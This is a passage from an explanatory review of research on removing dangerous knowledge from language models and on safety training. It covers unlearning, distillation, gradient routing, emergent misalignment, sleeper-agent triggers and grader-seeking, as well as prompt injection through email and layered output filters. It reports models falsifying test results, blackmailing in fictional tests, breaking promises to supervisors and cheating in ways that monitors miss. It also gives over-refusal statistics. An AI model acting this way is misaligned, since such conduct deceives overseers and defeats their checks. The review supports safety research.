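Circuit breaking had the best balance of forgetting and general ability, and prompts recovered almost nothing from it. A developer who tested it only with prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but altering the model brought back nearly all of it. The four methods not shown ended between 64% and 71%. TAR was the most resistant, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading methods. They fine-tuned on biology papers, so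 the models may have relearned a little, but Deeb and Roger's result suggests that most of the knowledge had never been removed.

Prompts may also recover more unlearned knowledge in a longer exchange. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tested two models of similar size and found that many unlearning methods failed once the model could draw on earlier dialogue or received a signal to correct itself. Stronger unlearning held up better but made the models' responses worse. The test used only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether the models could also give useful long answers.

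### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves exactly as if it had never learned something could still retain it. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on the English half alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable.

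The bilingual model's outputs now matched those of the English-only model, so it appeared to have unlearned Korean perfectly. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, which showed that it had kept some knowledge of the language. They got a similar result when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

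After a new model with random starting weights was trained to imitate the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Developers already use this kind of training, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper models. The new model can learn only what the old one's outputs show, so it doesn't inherit anything hidden in the old weights.

In practice, a developer has no model that never learned the capability to distil from, so Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then distilled the result into a new model. The unlearning requires labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the distillation can use unlabelled text. Restoring the capability by retraining was much harder in the new models than in the unlearned ones, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. The method worked less well when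 the unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the unlearned model with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep, compared with 80% for entropy maximisation, and the model distilled from it was less resistant to retraining.

Training a whole new model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation:

Starting weights = (1 − d) × unlearned weights + d × s × random noise

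The number d sets how much of the old model to overwrite, and s sets the strength of the noise. When d is zero, nothing changes, and when both are one, the model starts from scratch. More damage made the knowledge harder to recover but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the model was as resistant to recovery of the knowledge as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60–80% as much computation.

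The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method to Gemma-2-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter model, to remove knowledge tested by WMDP. The model became more resistant to relearning but scored almost 5% lower on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower score to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original corpus. A company with more computation and the original data could repair the model for longer, but nobody has shown that this would restore its full ability.

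### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

A developer who has not yet started pretraining can also use gradient routing. During training, an algorithm calculates a gradient for each example, which determines how each weight should change. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes so that examples about a chosen topic alter only a chosen part of the network. After training, the developer deletes that part.

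Gradient routing requires labels, so the developer could instead filter out the labelled examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that routing also deals with examples the labels miss. Once the part of the network chosen to learn a topic has learned about it, that part helps the model predict unlabelled text on the same topic. The rest of the network then has less error to correct and learns less from that text, an effect they call absorption.

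Researchers tested routing by trying to remove stories about forests from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. When some of the forest stories were unlabeled, routing removed more than filtering did, but it made the model worse at other stories. When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering was the hardest to undo by retraining.

They also trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the chosen part at first damaged the model broadly, raising its loss by 1.687 on biology text related to weapons and by 1.939 on general web text. After a brief repair and retraining on two of the biology documents, the deletion still had a specific but fairly small effect, with loss 0.182 above its original level on biology text and 0.032 above it on web text.

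Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. Articles labelled as biology could change only these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the model normally on the remaining text. The method needed about 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

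Researchers measured absorption in smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing Spanish. In one case, the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the amount missed. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

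*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The researchers added a small removable module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured a model's knowledge of a subject as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error. With labels on only half the data, a model with 800 million parameters scored 60% on the removed subjects, compared with 85% for a filtered model. Even 60% is far from complete ignorance, because general text teaches a model a lot about predicting specialised text.

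With complete labels, routing closely matched filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both removed more in larger models. Routing also produces several models from one training run, since the developer can switch on whichever modules a user is allowed to have, while filtering needs a separate run for each model. A simpler approach, similar to one that Rathi and Radford suggested, is to train a model on filtered data and then train a separate adapter for each subject. This worked about as well as routing when the labels were complete, but worse when labels were missing or the developer switched on several adapters together.

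Roland and colleagues measured only prediction error, and trained just one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They also don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the network. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied routing to reinforcement learning, in models with up to eight billion parameters. When the method detects an unintended behaviour, only a removable adapter learns from that example, and the method doubles the adapter's update to make up for the blocked one.

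### What it costs to get the capability back

Shilov and colleagues provide the clearest ranking because they retrained models of the same size on the same mixture of biology and other text. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to match one trained on all the data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The recovery ratio is calculated on the assumption that the strictly filtered model has to learn biology from scratch.

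| Method | Biology text needed | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens | 0.14 |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens | 0.92 |
| Gradient routing | 92 million tokens | 1.00 |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens | 1.00 |

By this measure, RMU mostly suppressed what the model knew, while routing removed it about as thoroughly as filtering did. Roland and colleagues found the same ranking with entropy maximisation in place of RMU. At its strongest, distillation after unlearning matched filtered retraining, so it belongs near routing and filtering, but its exact place is unclear because Lee and colleagues did not compare it with routing.

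Refusal training is the least durable method or close to it, since Qi and colleagues removed many of Llama 2's refusals with five updates. Circuit breaking and other unlearning methods are probably only a little more durable, because 16 steps could undo them. This comparison is rough, because the first experiment measured willingness to answer harmful requests and the second measured correct answers about biology.

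Training step counts are especially misleading when compared across studies. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models for 10,000 steps, while Shilov and colleagues needed only 350 to restore biology to theirs. But each of Shilov's steps contained about 260,000 tokens of biology text and each of O'Brien's about 30,000, so O'Brien used only about three times as much text. O'Brien's models were also 27 times as large and faced a different kind of test. Roland and colleagues stopped at about half a million tokens for every method, so their results show which models resist a small amount of retraining, but not how much a full recovery would take.

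Korean made up half of the training data in Lee's experiment, and biology made up less than 4% in Shilov's. Dangerous knowledge would probably be a much smaller share of a real corpus, and the model would be far larger than any that researchers have used to test distillation or routing for this purpose.

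## Does the answer change when the harm is the model's own conduct?

A model working as an agent can do harm while carrying out a harmless request. Told to get a program through its tests, it might alter the tests and report success. Filtering the training data does little to prevent this. To falsify a report, a model has to read files, write plausible text and anticipate what the reader will check, which are skills it also needs to write an honest report. Unlike specialised knowledge, deception does not come from a small set of documents that a developer could remove.

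Filtering could still help in a few cases. *Alignment Pretraining* points out that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching, and a developer could filter these out. Otherwise, safety depends mostly on the model's disposition. Training can change that disposition, but the effects can extend well beyond anything visible in the training data.

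### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for the security flaws, and the replies did not warn about them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational. The flaws alone therefore did not explain the change, and it seemed to matter that the assistant was harming someone who trusted it.

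In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, and subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A filter for crime or violence would have removed none of the car advice.

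Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. Because a reward carries much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on something the model already represents.

They attribute this to the model learning to play a different character. During pretraining, a model learns to write in the voices of many kinds of people, and post-training teaches it to write as one of them, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then make a less pleasant character more prominent. To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to compare GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. Strengthening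 it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocked a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model's activity during fine-tuning. This reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing. Adding the directions to a model without the harmful fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how to teach that behaviour without causing broad misalignment.

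If misaligned characters come from pretraining, a developer might try removing text about villains from the corpus. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced features linked to misalignment to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on requests and responses derived from the same content did. Training on text about villains therefore seems to affect a model much less than training on a villain's replies.

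Other papers offer rival explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training. That erosion can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues saw just as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that the assistant's character shifts, but proposes that the model's ability to represent characters also breaks down.

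### Why deleting the bad examples may not help

A developer who finds an unwanted trait in a model could look for the fine-tuning examples that show it and delete them. In June 2026, Engels and Nanda reported that this can work poorly. They studied Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which, after fine-tuning, often doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

To find the source of both traits, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied which model wrote the answers. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the answers were the ones included in the Olmo data. Answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave results similar to those from the Olmo answers.

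They then narrowed the search to the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date and the 540 where an answer involved role play. The first group controlled the confusion about dates and the second controlled blackmail:

| Answers used for the relevant prompts | Answers used for all other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes, almost as before |

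A replacement answer shows the model what to do in that situation, while deletion leaves it to generalise from the remaining examples. Engels and Nanda considered seven possible reasons why the trait survives deletion. Pretraining could not have made the trait permanent, because changing the answers removed it. They also thought a hidden signal in the answers was unlikely, because such a signal passes only between models with the same starting weights, and the two Gemini models had different ones. Two main possibilities remained. Mild forms of the behaviour may escape the filter, or the model may infer from all its examples what sort of assistant would write them and then adopt that assistant's other traits.

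The second possibility would make filtering very difficult, because any example could contribute. Blackmail also rose when the researchers used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset. For each prompt, Gemini's answer or the one in the Olmo data was a refusal. Few developers would think to remove refusals to prevent blackmail.

Changing which model writes the answers does not fix every trait. A third trait, Gemini's tendency to express distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, depended on the choice of prompts and hardly at all on which model wrote the answers. A new source also brings its own traits, since the trained models' scores tended to follow those of the models they learned from.

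### Pretraining on text about AI

Text about AI gives a model examples of how AI systems behave, and much of it describes them behaving badly. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether such text affects the model's own conduct. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. For two others, they left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, amounting to about 1% of the training data. The AI systems behaved well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

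This filtering was meant to change what the model would choose, whereas filtering hazardous biology is meant to remove a skill. Even the unfiltered model had no special skill to lose. The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions in two groups. Each question offered an acceptable action and a tempting but misaligned one, such as deceiving the developer to avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the first group but not those in the second, whose questions came from textbooks.

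| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. The good examples often showed an AI system considering and then rejecting the misaligned action, whereas the filtered model had seen almost nothing about how an AI system should act in such a situation. This resembles the difference between deleting and replacing answers in the Gemini experiment.

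The researchers then gave every model the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on bad examples also chose it less often than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found with posts from 4chan.

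A developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining to use this method. Models given the good examples throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for models given them only in an extra stage at the end, about 1% of the total. The method lowered average scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

The evidence has important limits. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and these models were too weak to attempt long tasks. The safety part of the post-training dealt mostly with harmful requests, so it was a weak comparison on questions about deception or seeking power. The training also did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now common. The good examples did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

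### Good conduct that depends on the situation

A model that behaves well in every test may behave badly in circumstances the tests leave out. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* by training models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The behaviour persisted through safety training. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately, the result did not show that ordinary training would produce anything similar.

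Dubiński and colleagues found that conditional misconduct can arise without anyone planning it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When they told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the code examples, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same formatting instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

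In another experiment, the cue was a topic, fish. One fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

These results make it less encouraging that Wang and colleagues fully suppressed emergent misalignment in their tests by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless examples. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. Insecure code presented as educational had seemed harmless in the original study, but it produced misconduct in a newer model, GPT-4.1, when the test questions resembled the training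 prompts. Training on harmless examples reduced misconduct even when the cues were present, but it made the remaining misconduct harder to find.

A more worrying condition would be the model's belief about what its grader, the usually automated scorer in reinforcement learning, will reward. A model that is honest because the grader rewards honesty behaves just like one that would be honest anyway, so training with that grader cannot separate them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader wanted. In each copy, the documents also described another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, as wanting the reverse. The measure is

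Grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader supposedly wants it − rate when the grader supposedly wants the opposite

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader against the other authority.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either break the promise or fail its task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

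Later versions might just have learned the documents better. To check, the researchers used harmless preferences about coding style and also tested conflicts between authorities other than the grader. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that encouraged cheating on tests raised the average gap on one coding preference from 33 to 86 points.

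The study shows that reinforcement learning can make good conduct more dependent on what a model expects a grader to reward. It does not show how the released o3 would behave, because the versions studied had no safety training. But a developer would have trouble confirming that safety training had worked on such a model, since it might behave well on the safety test just to get a good score. Højmark and colleagues saw signs of this, including a model that sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

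The training stage that matters most may differ between developers. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) attributes most of Gemini's safety-related traits to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and warns against assuming the same of other models.

### Does suppressed misconduct return?

Safety-trained models can lose their refusals after a little further training, and suppressed misconduct might return in the same way. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to misbehave, suppressed the misconduct, and then trained them again to see whether it came back. They tested a narrow kind of misconduct, following hints that point to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, and a broad kind, the misalignment that follows training on insecure code.

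They compared their own method, PEARL, with supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning. PEARL is a form of reinforcement learning that also starts the model partway through recorded bad answers and rewards it for recovering. Qi, Panda and colleagues had trained refusals in a similar way. The table gives results for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For the narrow misconduct, the table shows how often the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one suggested by a hint.

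| Stage | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary reinforcement learning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Narrow: after 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Narrow: after 2,000 examples of following hints | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| Broad: after suppression | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Broad: after 18,000 insecure-code examples | 14.8% | 6.3% | under 2% |

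Before suppression, the rates were 70.3% for narrow misconduct and 29.5% for broad misconduct. Unrelated training brought back some of the narrow misconduct but hardly any of the broad kind. Training on the original bad examples brought back more, especially in models suppressed with supervised fine-tuning. Before that training, supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning had looked almost equally good at suppressing broad misconduct. The method of suppression therefore matters a great deal, and a low rate right afterwards is weak evidence that the suppression will last.

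In the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after 2,000 examples of following hints, perhaps because the researchers could write examples aimed directly at the hints. They also knew which behaviour they wanted to suppress and had recordings of it, but a developer has neither that knowledge nor recordings when nobody has noticed the misconduct. The main test of broad misconduct used eight standard questions, so a low score does not rule out the conditional misconduct that Dubiński and colleagues found with cues from the training data.

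### Character or prohibitions?

The methods so far mostly target particular bad behaviours. Some researchers think developers should instead teach a model good character and the reasons for acting well, because no list of prohibitions can cover every situation an agent will meet. The best evidence for this comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic changed its safety training after Claude 4 models blackmailed people in fictional tests. They attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in the earlier training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI systems in dramatic stories.

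They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to act unethically in situations very like the tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them careful advice, with no situations like the tests. Training on it reduced misconduct to about 1%. Getting the same result from situations like the tests took about 28 times as much text. The quality of the advice was crucial, because the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

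Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement in alignment also lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which used the newer methods. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) likewise favors describing a model's character over giving it rules tied to particular situations.

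Baines, Bostock and colleagues (*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026) found that principles taught through documents can be fragile. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured saving money over the charter, this fell to 13%. The model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

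Reading the charter also only partly taught the model to follow rules that fine-tuning had not demonstrated. It followed these rules 53% of the time, which is far from reliable, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. Baines and colleagues used a simple invented task and publicly known methods, and they expect AI companies to have better methods.

Kutasov and colleagues tested persistence with rewards that supported good conduct, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested rewards that opposed the character. They taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to a disguised form of request. Halfway through this training, the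 model with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of new disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were about the same.

The constitution did change how the models reasoned. In 92% of the harmful answers from models trained on it, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". For the original model, the figure was only 34%. Someone reading the reasoning could look for such excuses. But when training rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks, automated monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats in one of two tests, apparently because these models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

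Khursheed and colleagues compared three constitutions. One gave no reasons for its rules, one told the model to follow them because the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from American interests. The reasons made little difference. This is weaker evidence against Kutasov and colleagues than it may seem, because national interest is a strange reason not to hurt people, and the researchers trained only one small model on each constitution.

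Some effects of the character training persisted in behaviour that the later training did not reward. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks that stated an exploitable scoring rule. After learning to give harmful answers, they lied only a little more than before, while the original model lied more often. A developer who teaches a model good character therefore still has to find and correct the rewards that favour bad conduct. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that such rewards may also teach the model to pay more attention to the grader.

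## When is trained avoidance enough in practice?

Trained avoidance works best when nobody is trying to get around it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argued that developers should expect little from it otherwise in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, a December 2023 essay on the blog AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology). By "model alignment" they meant mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they did not analyze output filters. They thought that changes to pretraining might be more robust but could make a model worse at legitimate tasks.

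Their argument still fits ordinary chatbot use well. For intentional harm, though, much depends on whether the attacker has a copy of the model or can only send requests to the developer's computers.

### Ordinary users

Narayanan and colleagues credit reinforcement learning from human feedback with making consumer chatbots possible. GPT-3 could already write a homework essay, but a prompt that merely mentioned Muslims could lead it to repeat offensive stereotypes. A couple of weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Meta released its Galactica model and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Users could still get offensive text out of ChatGPT, but only by trying to.

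Recent measurements are consistent with this. In September 2026, Anthropic published two rates for several of its models. The harmless response rate is the share of clearly harmful requests that the model answered without helping with the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of sensitive but acceptable requests that the model declined. The tests used single-message requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic switched off its output filters for these tests, so the results mostly reflect training, although in the consumer app the model also received standing instructions that included safety guidance.

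| Model | Harmless responses, no instructions | Harmless responses, consumer app | Over-refusals, no instructions | Over-refusals, consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not available | 0.03% | not available |

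The harmful requests in this test explicitly asked for dangerous material. A model that refuses nearly all of them is unlikely to produce such material when someone asks for help with a recipe, although the test did not measure this directly. The over-refusal rates suggest that training a model to be safe no longer has to make it overcautious. However, those rates come from Anthropic's own test requests, and other people might disagree about which requests are harmful and which are merely sensitive.

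Some of the failures are also debatable. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then offer practical details meant to reduce the danger. In one case it did not give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, even though many discouraged drug use.

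Standing instructions cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, while over-refusals rose from zero to 0.34%. A company that builds its own product on the model does not get those instructions automatically, so it has to write good ones itself.

Training is less adequate when an ordinary user gives the model access to private data or lets it act. Narayanan and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a malicious email to someone whose assistant reads their inbox. The assistant may treat text in the email as an instruction and hand over personal data. The harm is intentional, but it comes from a third party rather than the user. Narayanan and colleagues call it "extremely dubious" to make alignment the main defence in such products.

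Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 resisted this kind of attack better than any earlier Anthropic model on one outside benchmark. A developer should still restrict which files and accounts an agent can reach, and require the user's approval for actions that are hard to reverse. These measures also help when an agent breaks rules to finish its task.

### Users who keep trying

A failure rate that hardly matters to an ordinary user gives a persistent one many chances. If each attempt has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer, and the attempts are independent, then

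P(at least one harmful answer in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Fable 5.1's failure rate in the consumer app, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 38% chance of succeeding at least once. Without the standing instructions, the chance would be 99.6%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse one request every time and answer another every time. An answer that fails Anthropic's strict grading may also be useless to an attacker. But the formula leaves out that an attacker can learn from each refusal and reword the request.

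Longer conversations are another weakness. Anthropic had a model play users who gradually steered the conversation towards harm. Without standing instructions or output filters, Mythos 5.1 did about as well overall as Mythos 5, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The consumer app's instructions helped close these gaps.

For many harms, occasional failures are tolerable. Narayanan and colleagues give the example of a teenager who uses a chatbot to write dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. The teenager uses a finished product and has neither the time nor the skill to modify a model. The provider can watch for suspicious requests and close the account. Narayanan and colleagues compare this to content moderation on social media, where a single failure usually does little damage. They also point out that a trained model can recognise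 kinds of misuse its developers never thought of.

The comparison does not hold for a request about a pathogen, because one complete answer could be enough to cause harm, and closing the account afterwards would not retract the answer. For harms like this, a provider needs a barrier that does not depend on the model refusing.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's current models provide an example of such a barrier. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is more permissive.

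Safety training therefore gives both versions the same dispositions. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's announcement of an earlier pair, reports that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misconduct, including deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic expects the same of Fable 5.

Anthropic has described a cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1 in which a probe read the model's internal activity in every conversation and flagged anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examined the flagged conversations, and the system combined the two results to decide whether to block. This presumably saved computation, since only the flagged conversations went through the larger classifier.

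According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications now pass flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, both less capable models. During testing of Fable 5.1, the filter triggered so consistently on cybersecurity tasks that the system performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. To the public, the system therefore behaves as if it lacked a capability that the model has. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built from known crashes in an old version of Firefox.

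Filtering the training data could not have distinguished approved users from everyone else, because a single filtered model would have lacked the same knowledge whoever used it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives some idea of what approved users would have lost. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities and 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target. Anthropic's security product, which customers use to find flaws in their own code, also runs on Mythos 5.2.

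In biology, a model that saves time for a vetted scientist would also save time for a malicious user with the same access. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's risk assessment, which describes an exercise in which participants worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours. Of the 16 who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

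An access rule also makes safety depend less on how the model judges users' claims about themselves. This helps because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The rule resembles the separate capability control that Siddiqui and colleagues propose, but the rule allows exceptions.

Safety training is still necessary when users are vetted. An approved organisation may have a dishonest employee, or someone may steal its account. Once the filters are more permissive, the provider has to rely more on its own monitoring and on the model's refusals.

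### What the filters cost

Much of the downside of filtering is that it flags harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company knowingly accepted many false alarms in biology when it launched Fable 5, because misuse could be catastrophic and the filters let it offer the model to people in other fields. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate biologists.

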